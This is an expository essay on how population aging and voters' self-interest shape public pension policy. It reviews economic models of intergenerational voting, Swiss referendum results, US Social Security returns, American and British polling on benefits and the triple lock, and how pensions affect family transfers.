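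Razin, Sadka and Swagel (2002), in *The Aging Population and the Size of the Welfare State*, go further, arguing that aging can shrink the whole scheme. If the deciding voter is still a net payer, more dependents make a given benefit more expensive for that voter, who may then choose lower taxes. In the United States and western Europe, they found that labor taxes were lower and transfers less generous where the dependency ratio was higher. Critics objected that their measure of social transfers included unemployment benefits and that their statistical model did not account for how spending evolves over time. The later studies of pension spending mostly suggest the opposite.

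### Newer evidence

Recent studies have again found that aging changes how governments divide their budgets. Szymańska (2025), in *Demographic change and social expenditure*, found that aging was a key determinant of social spending in 36 OECD economies from 1999 to 2022. Irmen, Krelifa and Kuehnel (2025), in *Population Ageing, Economic Growth and the Composition of Government Expenditure*, found in OECD data for 2007 to 2018 that aging significantly raised spending on the elderly as a share of output. The result held both in ordinary regressions and with instrumental variables, which try to isolate the part of aging not caused by spending or other current conditions.

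Vlandas (2026), in *Aging advanced capitalist democracies*, uses data on 21 democracies since the 1960s to argue that older voters care more about pensions than others do and less about child care and education. They are also less likely to punish governments for unemployment or slow growth. As a result, he argues, governments protect pensions and spend less on public investment, which slows the economy. According to a reply in The Political Quarterly, however, old people disagree with one another and may not vote consistently enough to secure policies in their interest.

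Vlandas's evidence about what voters want makes it more plausible that politics, as well as the growing number of retirees, has raised pension budgets. But the share spent on pensions can grow even while each retiree's pension shrinks. The old may use their influence mainly to resist cuts, in which case the effect would be that benefits fall more slowly.

### How the forecasts have done

In Galasso and Profeta's model, Spain's contribution rate more than doubles by 2050, from 21.3 to 45.5 percent of wages. The population forecasts behind such figures look sound so far. In 2004, the forecast for the average OECD country in 2050 was 49.9 people aged 65 and over per 100 of working age. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) puts the figure at 52.

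It is too early to judge the Spanish forecast. Spain's dependency ratio is about 35, and the OECD projects that it will reach 74.4 by 2050 (Catalan News, *Spain to see second-largest surge in pensioners among OECD countries*, 2025). Applying the budget rule to the model's figures gives roughly 31 retirees per 100 workers in 2000 and 70 in 2050. Most of the predicted increase in contributions should therefore come in the next 25 years.

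Spain's legal contribution rate is also the wrong figure to compare with the forecast. Galasso and Profeta's 21.3 percent is the rate that would exactly cover the pensions in their model, while the legal rate was already 28.3 percent when they wrote. Comparing their figure with a later legal rate would show a rise that never happened.

The forecast depends heavily on how workers behave. When Galasso and Profeta assumed that people would work less as contributions rose, Spain's forecast contribution rate for 2050 fell from 45.5 to 37.5 percent. It fell to 33.8 percent when they also assumed that people would retire at 65 instead of 62.

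For Britain, the model predicted that the contribution rate would rise from 14.5 to 33.2 percent, or to 31.1 percent with retirement at 65, while the official projections of the time showed pension spending falling slightly. In the official figures, which Galasso and Profeta reproduce, aging adds 1.7 percent of GDP to spending between 2000 and 2050, but changes to the benefit formula subtract 2.5 percent. The official projection assumes that those changes will stand, while in the model the voters of 2050 choose the rate afresh.

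### Swiss voters and the retirement age

In most countries people vote for parties, so researchers have to guess how much pensions influenced the choice, but Swiss voters have decided directly on several pension reforms. Bello and Galasso (2018), in *The Politics of Aging and Retirement*, compared results from about 2,100 municipalities in three referendums on raising women's retirement age. In 1995 and 1998, 60 percent of voters supported an increase from 62 to 64. In 2017, 53 percent rejected a reform that would have raised it to 65.

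Support was lowest where many voters were approaching retirement. Where the share of voters aged 50 to 61 was ten percentage points higher, and the share aged 30 to 49 correspondingly lower, support was 2.8 points lower in 1995, 3.4 in 1998 and 2.1 in 2017. Surveys of individual voters fit this pattern. In 2017, women aged 50 to 61 were 13 points less likely to back the reform than women aged 30 to 49. Men in their fifties, whose retirement age would not change, were no more opposed than younger men.

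Municipalities with more people aged 68 and over were more favorable to a later retirement age. Bello and Galasso had expected this, since retirees keep their pensions either way and gain if the scheme's finances improve. But these municipalities were also more favorable to a 2017 corporate tax reform, which Bello and Galasso included as a check because age should not have affected support for it. Some other feature of older municipalities may therefore explain part of their support for a later retirement age. The surveys also show no extra support among people over 68 in the 2017 pension vote.

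Between 1995 and 2017, the share of voters aged 50 to 61 in the average municipality rose from 17 to 23 percent. Bello and Galasso calculate that this increase explains 7.2 to 10 percent of the fall in support for a later retirement age. Most of the fall must have other causes. One may be that the 2017 package also raised sales tax and lowered the minimum rate at which retirement savings turn into a pension, so people had more reasons to vote against it.

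Women in their fifties showed the clearest opposition in these votes. Most had not yet drawn a pension and would have to wait longer for one.

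## Why would workers vote for pensions they will draw only decades later?

A pension scheme that is a poor deal over a whole career can still be a good one for a worker of 45, who has already made about half the payments and has yet to receive any of the pension. The economist Edgar Browning built a theory of pension politics on this point in 1975, although Bohn (2003), in *Will Social Security and Medicare Remain Viable*, credits Henry Aaron with suggesting the idea in 1966.

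### The vote of the middle-aged

Suppose a country has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, and each stage of life lasts 20 years. Neither the population nor wages grow. Each young or middle-aged worker pays a tax of 1 per 20-year stage, which goes straight to the old. There are two workers per retiree, so each retiree receives a pension of 2. Savings earn 2 percent a year after inflation, so a payment 20 years away is worth 0.67 of the same payment today, and one 40 years away is worth 0.45.

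| Voter | Taxes still to pay | Value today | Pension still to come | Value today | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 now, 1 in 20 years | 1.67 | 2 in 40 years | 0.91 | −0.77 |
| Middle-aged | 1 now | 1 | 2 in 20 years | 1.35 | +0.35 |
| Old | None | 0 | 2 now | 2 | +2 |

If these people vote on whether to keep the scheme for good, it wins by two to one.

If we count the tax they paid 20 years ago, with interest, the middle-aged lose 1.14 on the scheme instead of gaining 0.35. But Browning treats that tax as a sunk cost, since it is gone however they vote now. His voters look only ahead, whereas Roosevelt expected workers to defend their pensions because of what they had already paid in. Because the majority leaves out part of the cost, Browning expected democracies to choose larger schemes than efficiency would justify.

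Whether a majority supports the scheme depends on the interest rate. Over a full career, people in this example pay 2 and get 2 back, a return of zero. The middle-aged double their money in 20 years, a return of 3.5 percent a year. If savings earned 4 percent, they would lose 0.09 by keeping the scheme, and the majority would turn against it.

The example also understates the cost of ending the scheme, since a government that closed it would probably still pay people who had already retired. Bohn finds that support for American pensions rises substantially if workers expect this. If workers in the example had to pay the tax of 1 for a final time, ending the scheme would cost a young worker 1, while keeping it would cost 0.77, so even the young would vote to keep it.

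### What American voters could expect

Galasso (2002), in *Social Security*, calculated the return that the median voter in each American presidential election from 1964 to 1996 could expect from their remaining years in the scheme. Galasso treated this voter as a married couple in their mid-forties, with the husband earning 70 percent of their wages. The calculation covers the payroll tax that the couple and their employers would pay until the couple turned 65, and the pensions the couple would draw afterwards, including a widow's pension. For the first four elections, the table compares this return with what the same money would have earned elsewhere.

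| Election | Median voter's age | Social Security | US stocks (S&P index) | US government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 46 | 9.8% | 0.7% | −3.8% |
| 1968 | 46 | 8.0% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 1972 | 44 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 1976 | 45 | 6.3% | 9.4% | 5.0% |

The return fell because the payroll tax rose and the median voter became younger after 18-year-olds got the vote. By 1976 stocks would have been the better investment, although much riskier. For the later elections, Galasso estimated pension returns between 5.7 percent (1984) and 7.0 percent (1996), while stocks had averaged 5.6 percent since 1964.

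These later estimates assume that Congress would neither raise the tax nor cut benefits much. For the median voter of 1996, who reached 65 around 2017, that assumption has been nearly right. *Internal Real Rates of Return Under the OASDI Program for Hypothetical Workers* (Rose and Burkhalter 2025), an official actuarial note, reports that the scheme can pay full benefits through 2033 and could pay about 81 percent of them in 2035, when this voter will be 83.

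Returns over a whole career are much lower. Rose and Burkhalter put them at about 3.3 percent for couples born in 1949 or 1955 in which the husband earned the average wage and the wife a little under half of it. If the husband earned a little under half the average and the wife a quarter, the return is 4.9 percent. Galasso's couple would fall between these two. Rose and Burkhalter also include disability insurance, but much of the gap between their figures and 7 percent presumably arises because Galasso leaves out the first two decades of payments.

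Young workers still have a whole career of taxes to pay. An unmarried man born in 2004 with average earnings can expect a return of 2.4 percent under current law, or 1.3 percent if benefits fall to what current taxes can cover. But the benefit formula favors people on low wages. Under current law, a man of the same age who earns a quarter of the average wage can expect 5.0 percent, while one who always earns at least the maximum taxable amount can expect 1.0 percent. Some young workers may therefore have reason to vote with the old, and Galasso and Profeta describe models in which retirees and low-paid workers together form the majority.

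Bohn used a different method and also found that the median voter, at about 45, gained from keeping Social Security. When Bohn presented the first version of this work in 1998, most of the audience seemed convinced that a major reform was coming. Five years later Congress was debating new drug benefits for the old, and the payroll tax rate is still what it was in 1990. This supports the theory only weakly, because most other explanations of why pensions last lead to the same prediction. The finding also depends on the interest rate. Galasso reports that in Bohn's earlier calculations, the programs kept majority support if the alternative investment earned 3.7 percent but lost it at 6 percent.

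### Why would the next voters pay?

In Browning's model, people vote only once. The middle-aged in the example give up 1 for a pension worth 1.35 today. If later voters can end the scheme, the middle-aged should vote for it only if they think they have at least a 74 percent chance of getting the pension.

Economists usually explain this confidence with a game between generations, an idea Peter Hammond introduced in 1975. Suppose all voters pay the old their pension if every earlier generation paid, and otherwise pay nothing. A middle-aged voter could save 1 by ending the scheme, but the next voters would then withhold a pension worth 1.35, so paying is the better choice.

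The threat of losing their own pensions keeps workers paying only if the next voters would carry it out. They would, because once the system has collapsed, they expect no pensions from their successors whether they pay or not, so they would only lose money by paying. The arrangement therefore needs no contract or court to enforce it. Each generation pays out of self-interest, as long as it expects the next one to reason the same way.

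One default need not end the scheme forever. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, uses a milder rule in which voters withhold the pension only from the generation that defaulted. Payments then resume, and the voters who withheld the pension receive their own later because they followed the rule. If they paid the defaulters anyway, they would lose their own pensions.

### A known end and an unknown one

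Support for pensions breaks down if everyone knows when they will end. Suppose pensions are certain to stop in 2100. The middle-aged of 2080 would pay and get nothing back, so they vote no. The middle-aged of 2060 foresee this and expect no pension in 2080, so they vote no as well. The same reasoning applies to the voters of 2040 and then to today's, so the scheme collapses at once, decades before its official end. Reasoning from the last step to the first is called backward induction.

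Voters can keep supporting a pension scheme that they know will eventually collapse, as long as nobody knows when. Boldrin and Rustichini (1995), in *Equilibria with Social Security*, model a country where population growth varies unpredictably and a pension is worth voting for only while growth is high enough. In their model, voters keep the scheme even though they know that some generation will pay into it without being repaid.

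Suppose the scheme in the example has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in each 20-year period. The pension is then worth 0.9 × 1.35, or 1.21, to the middle-aged, which is still more than the 1 they pay. The scheme has only a 35 percent chance of lasting 200 years and almost none of lasting 1,000. But the middle-aged never know when they vote that they will lose, so the backward reasoning cannot start.

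A forecast shortfall is also different from a known end to pensions. After the American shortfall expected in 2034, revenue would still cover most of each pension, so a 45-year-old who believes the forecast has reason to expect a smaller pension rather than none.

### Objections to the game

The game has too many possible outcomes. If voters expect later voters to reject pensions, their best choice is to reject them too, so a country without pensions can be just as stable as one with them. Pensions of many different sizes can also last. Galasso and Profeta report that the theory has drawn strong criticism because it allows almost any pension and so predicts very little.

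Theorists have responded by adding restrictions to their models. In one, later voters may only continue or abandon the scheme that the first voters chose. In another, the old can veto any change, which rules out many of the outcomes. But as Galasso and Profeta note, constitutions don't give retirees such a veto.

Bohn suggests that public debate may help determine the outcome. When politicians call pensions a moral obligation, they give workers a reason to expect that later voters will pay, which can persuade even workers who care only about themselves to support pensions. But if enough workers doubt that they will get a pension, they have a reason to vote against the scheme, and ending it would leave them without one.

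Another objection is that Rangel's rule requires voters to know the whole history of payments. If the last generation did not pay, a voter has to know whether it defaulted or was rightly punishing an earlier default. That depends on what happened before, and so on back to the beginning. Rangel cites a proof by Venkataraman Bhaskar that if voters can see only a fixed number of past decisions and don't choose at random, the only stable outcome in games of this type is that nobody pays. This is a serious problem for unwritten customs, but it seems less serious for national pensions, because the public record of laws and payments goes back to the founding of each scheme.

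Later voters have not promised to pay these pensions, but Bohn points out that American law continues the payments unless the House, the Senate and the president agree to stop them. Payments on the national debt don't continue automatically in the same way, because Congress has to keep raising the legal limit on borrowing. Bohn concludes that ending Social Security would take a broader political consensus than defaulting on the debt. This makes a sudden refusal to pay pensions less likely, though it doesn't explain why a determined majority wouldn't end them.

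Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt avoid these problems by dropping the repeated game between generations. In their model, parties compete for retirees' votes, so transfers continue even if voters remember nothing and everyone knows which period is the last. This explains why politicians tax workers, but it gives workers little reason to support the tax.

Pensions also raise the return workers earn on their savings, which Boldrin and Rustichini, in *Political Equilibria with Social Security*, count as another reason to vote for pensions. But according to Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt, the higher return could win over working-age voters who expected no pension themselves only if interest rates responded very strongly to saving.

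### Schools in exchange for pensions

Rangel extends the game to explain why selfish voters would pay for other people's children to go to school. Adults have already had their own schooling, so later voters can't punish them for refusing to fund schools by taking it away. So if schooling were the only thing people voted on, selfish voters would never pay for it.

The threat of losing their pensions can lead the middle-aged to pay for schools. Suppose voters pay pensions only to old people who supported both pensions and schools when they were younger. In the example, the middle-aged gain 0.35 each from the pension scheme, so they would pay up to that much for schools to avoid losing it. For this to work, voters need an exchange other than school funding that depends on cooperation between generations. They must also gain from continuing it and make it conditional on paying for schools.

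The value of schooling therefore doesn't affect whether voters can sustain it. The bargain can hold with mediocre schools if they cost each middle-aged voter 0.30, but it fails at 0.40 even if every child would gain ten times as much. Guaranteeing pensions can also hurt schools. If the law protected half the pension and half the tax whatever voters did, the middle-aged would have only 0.17 to lose, so they would pay no more than that for schools.

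Most voters are not this selfish, and many would pay something for schools without any threat. Rangel argues that they would still pay too little if they valued children's schooling but not everything the children gain from it. In 1977, the economists Pogue and Sgontz described a simpler link between the two programs. Better-educated workers earn more, so a given contribution rate brings in more money for the pensions of the people who paid for their schooling.

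In *Political viability of intergenerational transfers. An empirical application*, Michailidis and Patxot (2018) used data on taxes and benefits at each age to see where a majority would gain from such a bargain. They divided adults into seven ten-year age groups and assumed that people work until 70. For each group, they added up the pensions still to come and subtracted the contributions still to pay, discounting future amounts at the country's real interest rate. The table gives their results for three of the 16 countries with suitable data, in dollars per person adjusted for price differences.

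| Age | Germany, 2003 | United States, 2003 | South Korea, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | −43,184 | −63,071 | −30,272 |
| 31–40 | −7,935 | −37,726 | −24,535 |
| 41–50 | 60,574 | 15,610 | −15,987 |
| 51–60 | 147,478 | 81,181 | −6,373 |
| 61–70 | 232,267 | 148,336 | 2,824 |
| 71–80 | 288,043 | 195,378 | 9,815 |
| 81–90 | 143,717 | 101,788 | 1,888 |

The German and American figures follow Browning's pattern, in which people under 40 lose and those in their forties and older gain. If each age group had one vote, pensions would win in 13 of the 16 countries. When Michailidis and Patxot weighted the groups by their actual size, pensions won in nine. The result changed in Brazil, Costa Rica, India and Mexico because they had so many young adults.

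In this model, the combined program of pensions and schools won in eight countries, including Germany, Japan and Sweden. It failed in the United States, where only 34 percent of voters would gain. Americans in their forties would gain from pensions, but less than they would pay in school taxes. People over 80 vote against schools in every country because they will die before later voters can punish them.

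The United States nevertheless pays for both public pensions and public schools. Either American schools have other sources of support, such as parents, or the calculation leaves out something voters value. When Michailidis and Patxot included health care and all other public transfers, a majority of Americans did gain.

The method also assumes that today's workers will eventually receive the same benefits as people who were old in the single year studied. This underestimates what workers will receive where a pension scheme is young and few retirees have full contribution records, which may explain part of the South Korean result. The study shows only whether a majority would gain from the bargain, and provides no evidence that voters would withhold pensions from a generation that had neglected its schools.

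Michailidis and Patxot find that population aging strengthens support. Pensions would have received 46 percent of the vote with Japan's 1950 population, 65 percent with its 2004 population, and 75 percent with the population forecast for 2051. This follows from the sunk-cost argument. The prediction for schools is harder to reconcile with Vlandas's evidence that older voters care less than others about education.

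### The payer's own pension

In the example, if the people who pay will never receive a pension themselves, the middle-aged now lose 1 and the young lose 1.67, so only the old vote yes. Threatening to withhold pensions has no effect on voters who were never going to get one, and they also have no pension to protect by funding schools.

Apart from the effect on interest rates, every reason given here for workers to vote for pensions depends on their expecting to receive one. They have to believe that they will reach pension age and qualify, and that the next generation of workers will pay because it expects pensions of its own.

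## What do young and working-age people say about pensions?

A person can like public pensions, refuse to pay more for them and still oppose cutting them, so a poll about one of these attitudes doesn't reliably predict the others. Younger Americans overwhelmingly say Social Security is important, but those under 30 are far more willing than older Americans to cut benefits. In Britain, more young people want to keep the current rule for raising pensions than want to drop it, though many have no opinion.

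### Age and income in older surveys

Busemeyer, Goerres and Weschle used a 1996 survey of about 18,500 people in 14 countries, counting East and West Germany separately, in *Attitudes towards redistributive spending in an era of demographic ageing*. Respondents said whether the government should spend more or less on several programs, with a reminder that "much more" might require a tax increase. The table shows the difference in the chance of wanting more spending between retirees and working people aged 30 to 59, and between people with fairly low and fairly high incomes (the third and seventh tenths of the income distribution).

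| Average gap, percentage points | By age | By income |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 6 | 7 |
| Health care | 4 | 4 |
| Education | 7 | 3 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5 | 9 |

On pensions, income mattered slightly more than age. The averages also don't show the direction of each gap. Retirees were 16 points more likely than workers to want higher pension spending in East Germany and 11 points more likely in France, but 6 to 13 points less likely in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Retirees therefore do not seem to push single-mindedly for bigger pensions everywhere.

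*Does aging affect preferences for welfare spending?* (Sørensen, 2013) found that even teenagers, on average, want higher pension spending. It used surveys of more than 80,000 people in 22 countries between 1985 and 2006. On a scale from −1 (spend much less on pensions) to +1 (spend much more), the oldest people scored about 0.16 higher than the youngest. Because the surveys spanned many years, Sørensen could try to separate the effect of getting older from differences between generations. After he accounted for when people were born, the gap fell to about 0.07. By that estimate, an average teenager would move from 0.39 to 0.46 by old age.

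This split depends on an assumption, because age and survey year together determine birth year, so the data alone can't separate the effects of all three. Sørensen assumed that age has the same effect on everyone in a ten-year age group, and that birth year has the same effect on everyone born in the same decade.

Both studies measured demand for more spending, but not what people thought the government should give up for it. Sørensen cites a 2001 study in which Boeri, Börsch-Supan and Tabellini asked people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain whether the government should move money from pensions to unemployed people and young job seekers, or the other way round. Older people leaned toward pensions and younger people toward job seekers.

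### What Americans would pay and what they would cut

In October 2025, YouGov polled 2,000 Americans for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long argued for private retirement accounts. Eighty-three percent viewed Social Security favorably, and 77 percent opposed cutting benefits for current and future retirees.

The lobby group AARP found even more approval in July 2026, when 95 percent of 1,084 adults called Social Security important. Among people aged 18 to 49, 81 to 90 percent said it was important for the program to keep providing each type of help to future generations. The questions didn't mention costs, so respondents could agree without considering what they might have to give up.

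In Cato's polling, support for paying more depended on whether the increase was given as a percentage of wages or in dollars. Raising the payroll tax from 12.4 to 16.05 percent of wages had 55 percent support, but 77 percent refused to pay an extra $1,300 a year. Cato concludes that support collapses once people see the cost in dollars. For someone who earns $60,000, the higher rate would add $2,190 a year in tax, but employers pay half of the payroll tax, so the worker's share would be $1,095. That is between the $600 that 61 percent would accept and the $1,300 that most would not, so the answers conflict less than they seem to. Few respondents could have worked this out, though, since only 17 percent knew the current tax rate.

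The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Common Ground 2026* (2026), told 2,509 Americans how much of Social Security's shortfall each proposal would close. Sixty-two percent then supported raising workers' payroll tax from 6.2 to 6.5 percent, which adds $180 a year on a $60,000 salary. That is close to the 68 percent in Cato's poll who would pay $200. Larger majorities wanted to tax wages above $400,000 (79 percent) and reduce benefits for the top fifth of lifetime earners (65 percent). A smaller majority, 56 percent, accepted a full retirement age of 68. Together the four measures would close the whole shortfall, but majorities also favored two benefit increases that would reopen a fifth of it.

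The Program aims to show politicians where Democratic and Republican voters agree, and it chose proposals that majorities of both groups had supported in earlier polls. Its results therefore show that some solutions are popular, but not that Americans who learn the facts would support most reforms. It also reports answers by party rather than by age.

Cato's poll does show large differences by age:

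| Age | Would cut benefits for current and future retirees | Would protect current retirees even if younger workers pay more tax |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 47% | 47% at most |
| 30–44 | 26% (ages 30–54) | 57% |
| 45–54 | 26% (ages 30–54) | 74% |
| 55–64 | 10% | 84% |
| 65 and over | 6% | 89% |

People under 30 were the only group in which a majority, 53 percent, would rather cut current retirees' benefits than tax younger workers more. If about a fifth of the sample was under 30, the margin of error for this group is about five points, so the true share may be below half. The gap between young and old, however, is far too large to be due to chance. The question also left out other ways to pay, such as taxing high earners, which was the most popular solution in the Maryland survey.

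### The British triple lock

Since 2011 the British government has raised the state pension each April by the highest of price inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent. This rule, known as the triple lock, makes pensions grow faster than wages over time. Suppose prices rise by 10 percent and wages by 5 percent in one year, and prices rise by 2 percent and wages by 7 percent the next. Prices and wages both end up about 12 percent higher, but the pension rises by 10 percent and then 7 percent, so it ends up almost 18 percent higher.

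In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would change the triple lock from April 2030 and use the savings to help fund a National Care Service (Self, 2026, *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030*). Bell (2026), writing as a member of the government, explains the new formula in *The Future of the Triple Lock*. Pensions would rise by inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is higher, plus anything needed to keep their 2029–30 value relative to earnings. In the example above, the pension would rise by just under 13 percent in total. The government expects to save £15 billion a year by 2040.

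Support for the triple lock varies widely between polls. Age UK, a charity for older people, published *Strong public support for triple lock* (2022). The pension provider PensionBee ran the survey reported in Actuarial Post's *Triple lock sustainability creates generational tension*, and the investment firm AJ Bell ran the one in Professional Paraplanner's *Support for pensions triple lock wanes among younger generations* (2026). Both firms sell private pensions, so they may benefit when people doubt the state pension. The table compares these polls with a 2026 YouGov poll.

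| Poll | Position | All adults | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age UK | Keep it | 75% | – | 91% (over 60) |
| YouGov | Keep it | 66% | 44% (18–34) | – |
| PensionBee, in Actuarial Post | Maintain it | 48% | 21% (18–24) | 82% (over 65) |
| AJ Bell, in Professional Paraplanner | Make it permanent | 38% | 14% (Generation Z) | 68% (Baby Boomers) |

Young people who don't support keeping the triple lock are more often neutral than opposed. In YouGov's poll, 35 percent of people aged 18 to 34 took neither side and 21 percent opposed keeping it. Among those who took a side, about 68 percent of the young and 83 percent of all adults wanted to keep it. Leaving out the undecided therefore shrinks the gap between the young and all adults from 22 points to 15. Only 6 percent of all AJ Bell's respondents wanted to scrap the triple lock.

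YouGov also tested wording by asking different groups different questions. When it asked one group simply whether to change the triple lock, 37 percent were opposed, 26 percent were in favor and 36 percent didn't know. So two-thirds of Britons say they want to keep the rule, but little more than a third object when asked about changing it. Thirty-five percent supported replacing it with the higher of inflation or 2.5 percent, and 30 percent were against. The most popular change was raising the 2.5 percent minimum to 5 percent, which would have made pensions more generous.

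After Burnham's speech, YouGov's *Andy Burnham has announced he plans to change the triple lock* (2026) again described a switch to inflation or 2.5 percent, but added that the savings would help fund care. *Almost half of Brits support Burnham's proposal to scrap triple lock* (Herbert, 2026) reports that this time 48 percent were in favor, 28 percent were against, and a quarter didn't know. The question left out the protection relative to earnings, which might have made the plan more popular. People also seem to have judged the plan by who proposed it. YouGov's *Britons support changing triple lock to fund care service* reports support from 66 percent of Labour voters but only 27 percent of Reform UK supporters.

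The same evening, the polling company Survation showed 1,548 adults two clips from the speech and then questioned them for Mandate Research. In Survation's *Where will the public land on Andy Burnham's Triple Lock changes* (2026), 64 percent supported the change and 15 percent opposed it, and people over 55 backed it too. Respondents had just watched the prime minister make the case without hearing from an opponent, so this is probably close to the most support the plan could get.

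### Do young people expect a pension?

Only 34 percent of Americans under 30 think Social Security will exist when they retire, according to Cato. Among Americans generally, 30 percent think it won't and 36 percent aren't sure. These expectations are much gloomier than the official projection, which implies smaller pensions rather than none.

But in the same poll, 82 percent of workers expected Social Security to provide at least part of their retirement income. Many people who doubt that the program will survive must still be counting on it. Some may be expressing distrust of politicians when they say it won't exist, since 62 percent also said Congress had mostly broken its promises on the program.

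British confidence is also low. In April 2025 Opinium polled 1,500 people for Hargreaves Lansdown, an investment firm that sells private pensions. According to Tax Research UK's *Will the state pension survive* (2025), 17 percent expected the triple lock still to be in use when they retired, and only 11 percent of people aged 35 to 54 did. Another 46 percent thought there would be no state pension or weren't sure. Which?'s *Will the state pension still exist when you retire?* summarizes this as half of people not thinking it will exist, but that half includes people who weren't sure.

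*State pension 'unaffordable' for future retirees but Britons refuse reform* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 52 percent of Britons thought the current system would be unaffordable by the time people now in their thirties and forties retire, while 19 percent thought it would be affordable.

### Explaining the answers

Self-interest accounts for part of the pattern. Cato asked whether people would support a higher payroll tax to maintain benefits if today's workers got back less than they paid in. Fifty-four percent of people already drawing Social Security said yes, while 68 percent of everyone else said no. This fits the theory that workers pay because they expect a pension of their own.

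But many people are more generous than the theory predicts. Michailidis and Patxot calculated that Americans in their thirties stood to lose from the pension scheme. Yet 57 percent of people aged 30 to 44 would protect current retirees at younger workers' expense. Sørensen found that accounting for whether people had a job barely changed the effect of age on support for pensions.

People under 30 go against their self-interest in another way. In Cato's poll, 53 percent of them would cut benefits only for future retirees, including themselves, compared with 36 percent of people over 65. This makes more sense if they expect little from the program anyway. Fifty-three percent of them would also accept lower benefits in return for a guarantee of getting back what they and their employers had paid in, with interest.

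Young Americans also know less about how the program works. Half of those under 30 think the government saves or invests their taxes for them, and only 29 percent know that the money goes to current retirees. Cato argues that this ignorance protects Social Security, and that tolerance for the program could fall quickly if young workers understood its finances. Its own figures do little to support this, since the age group that knows least is also the most willing to cut benefits. But age affects both knowledge and willingness to cut benefits, so a better test would compare informed and uninformed people of the same age.

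Some people may support pensions because they worry about their own parents or think the old deserve help. Half of Cato's respondents under 30 would pay Social Security only to old people in financial need, compared with 17 percent of those over 65. Many young people who would cut pensions may therefore still want to protect poor retirees.

General sympathy for people on benefits doesn't explain the popularity of the triple lock. Only 40 percent of Britons told YouGov they wanted a similar guarantee for working-age benefits, and 36 percent wanted one for children's benefits. People may support the triple lock partly because their picture of pensioners is out of date. *What a ratchet!* (Curtice and Clegg, 2026), a critique of the triple lock from the Resolution Foundation think tank, finds that a typical pensioner household now has the same income as a typical working-age one. Pensioners are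 also less likely than other people to be poor.

The wording of poll questions probably affects answers largely because many people pay little attention to pensions. When Cato asked Americans whether they would rather raise taxes, cut benefits or borrow to cover the shortfall, 34 percent weren't sure. People who haven't thought much about pensions can easily favor either keeping a rule or changing it, depending on which the pollster mentions.

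### Is support weakening?

Today's young skeptics may come to defend pensions as they age, or each generation may keep its attitudes. Sørensen's results point more toward the second possibility, because more than half of the age gap disappeared once he accounted for when people were born. He expected support for generous pensions to decline as newer generations replaced older ones.

Two other studies Sørensen cites give less reason to expect a decline. Svallfors found that support for helping the old seemed to be rising in every age group in Sweden between 1981 and 2002. Fullerton and Dixon found that age and generation had only modest effects on American support for Social Security spending between 1984 and 2008.

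Recent British polls show no steady trend either. Support for keeping the triple lock, the most common answer to YouGov's regular question, was 45 percent in YouGov (2023), 51 percent in YouGov (2024) and 42 percent in YouGov (2025).

Today's young Americans may differ from earlier generations on pensions. In 1996, working Americans aged 30 to 59 were more likely than retirees to want higher pension spending. They are now in their sixties, seventies and eighties, so this generation did not come to support pensions only as it aged. Almost half of Americans under 30 would now cut benefits, according to a Cato survey. But Cato had told respondents that benefits could fall by about a quarter from 2033, while the 1996 question mentioned no shortfall. Asking today's young Americans the 1996 question would be a fairer test.

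## What do adult children gain from their parents' pensions?

Many workers who pay for public pensions have parents who live on one. If the government stopped paying pensions, these workers would save on taxes but might have to support their parents themselves.

Suppose a widow needs $20,000 a year, has savings of $100,000 and lives for another 15 years. With a public pension of $15,000 a year, she takes $5,000 a year from her savings and leaves $25,000 when she dies. Without the pension, her savings run out after five years, and her children pay $20,000 a year for the next ten. If we ignore interest, the pension saves the children $200,000 and adds $25,000 to their inheritance, which together equal the full $225,000 that the government pays her.

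In practice, adult children rarely gain this much, because parents usually spend part of a pension on living better, and some children wouldn't have helped their parents anyway. But parents can also pass on some of the benefit while they are alive, by giving money to their children or looking after grandchildren.

### Can families undo the transfer?

The economist Robert Barro argued in 1974 that families can cancel out a transfer between generations. Suppose the government taxes a daughter $1,000 to raise her mother's pension by $1,000. If the mother was already planning to leave her daughter money, she can leave $1,000 more, plus interest. If the daughter was already sending her mother money, she can send $1,000 less. In either case, neither of them ends up richer or poorer.

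If Barro is right, these families have little reason to oppose or defend pensions. His argument leaves out families in which no money would pass between parents and children without a pension. Some parents would like to take money from their richer children but can't leave them a debt in their wills. A public pension lets them do something similar.

Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff tested Barro's idea in 1997 on American parents who gave money to their adult children. If a parent gains a dollar and the child loses one, Barro's argument implies that the parent will give the child a dollar more. The three economists estimated an increase of less than 13 cents. Kathleen McGarry later objected that the test fails when parents are unsure what their children will earn, but the gap between the estimate and the prediction is large.

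### How much less do children give?

South Africa offers better evidence on pensions themselves. In the early 1990s its government raised black pensioners' benefits to the level white pensioners received. By 1993 the pension was 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65 if they passed a generous means test, whether or not they had ever contributed.

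*Do private transfers 'displace' the benefits of public transfers?* (Jensen, 2004) found that each rand of pension reduced the money that children living elsewhere sent home by 0.25 to 0.30 rand. A full pension therefore saved the children roughly 93 to 111 rand a month and left the pensioner about 260 to 280 rand better off. In rural Mexico, Amuedo-Dorantes and Juarez found that a pension for people over 70 reduced private gifts by 37 percent.

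A pension's effect on how much children help their parents depends partly on why they help. *Pensions and Depressive Symptoms of Older Adults in China* sets out two possibilities. Children who help because their parents are poor should give less once a pension arrives. Children who are repaying their parents for their upbringing, or who get something in return, may give as much or even more.

South Korea shows what can happen when children stop supporting their parents before public pensions can replace that support. The country's contributory pension began only in 1988, too late for people who were already old to contribute for long. In the national statistics office's surveys, the share of Koreans who thought families alone should support aging parents fell from about 71 percent in 2002 to 27 percent in 2018. In 2020 about 40 percent of Koreans over 65 had incomes below half the national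 median, compared with 14 percent across the OECD.

The Korean government responded with a tax-financed pension for most old people in 2008 and enlarged it in 2014. When old Koreans do receive a pension, some of the benefit goes to their children. Jung and colleagues found in 2016 that receiving a public pension did not raise old people's total spending, because their children and siblings sent them less money.

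### What flows back to the young?

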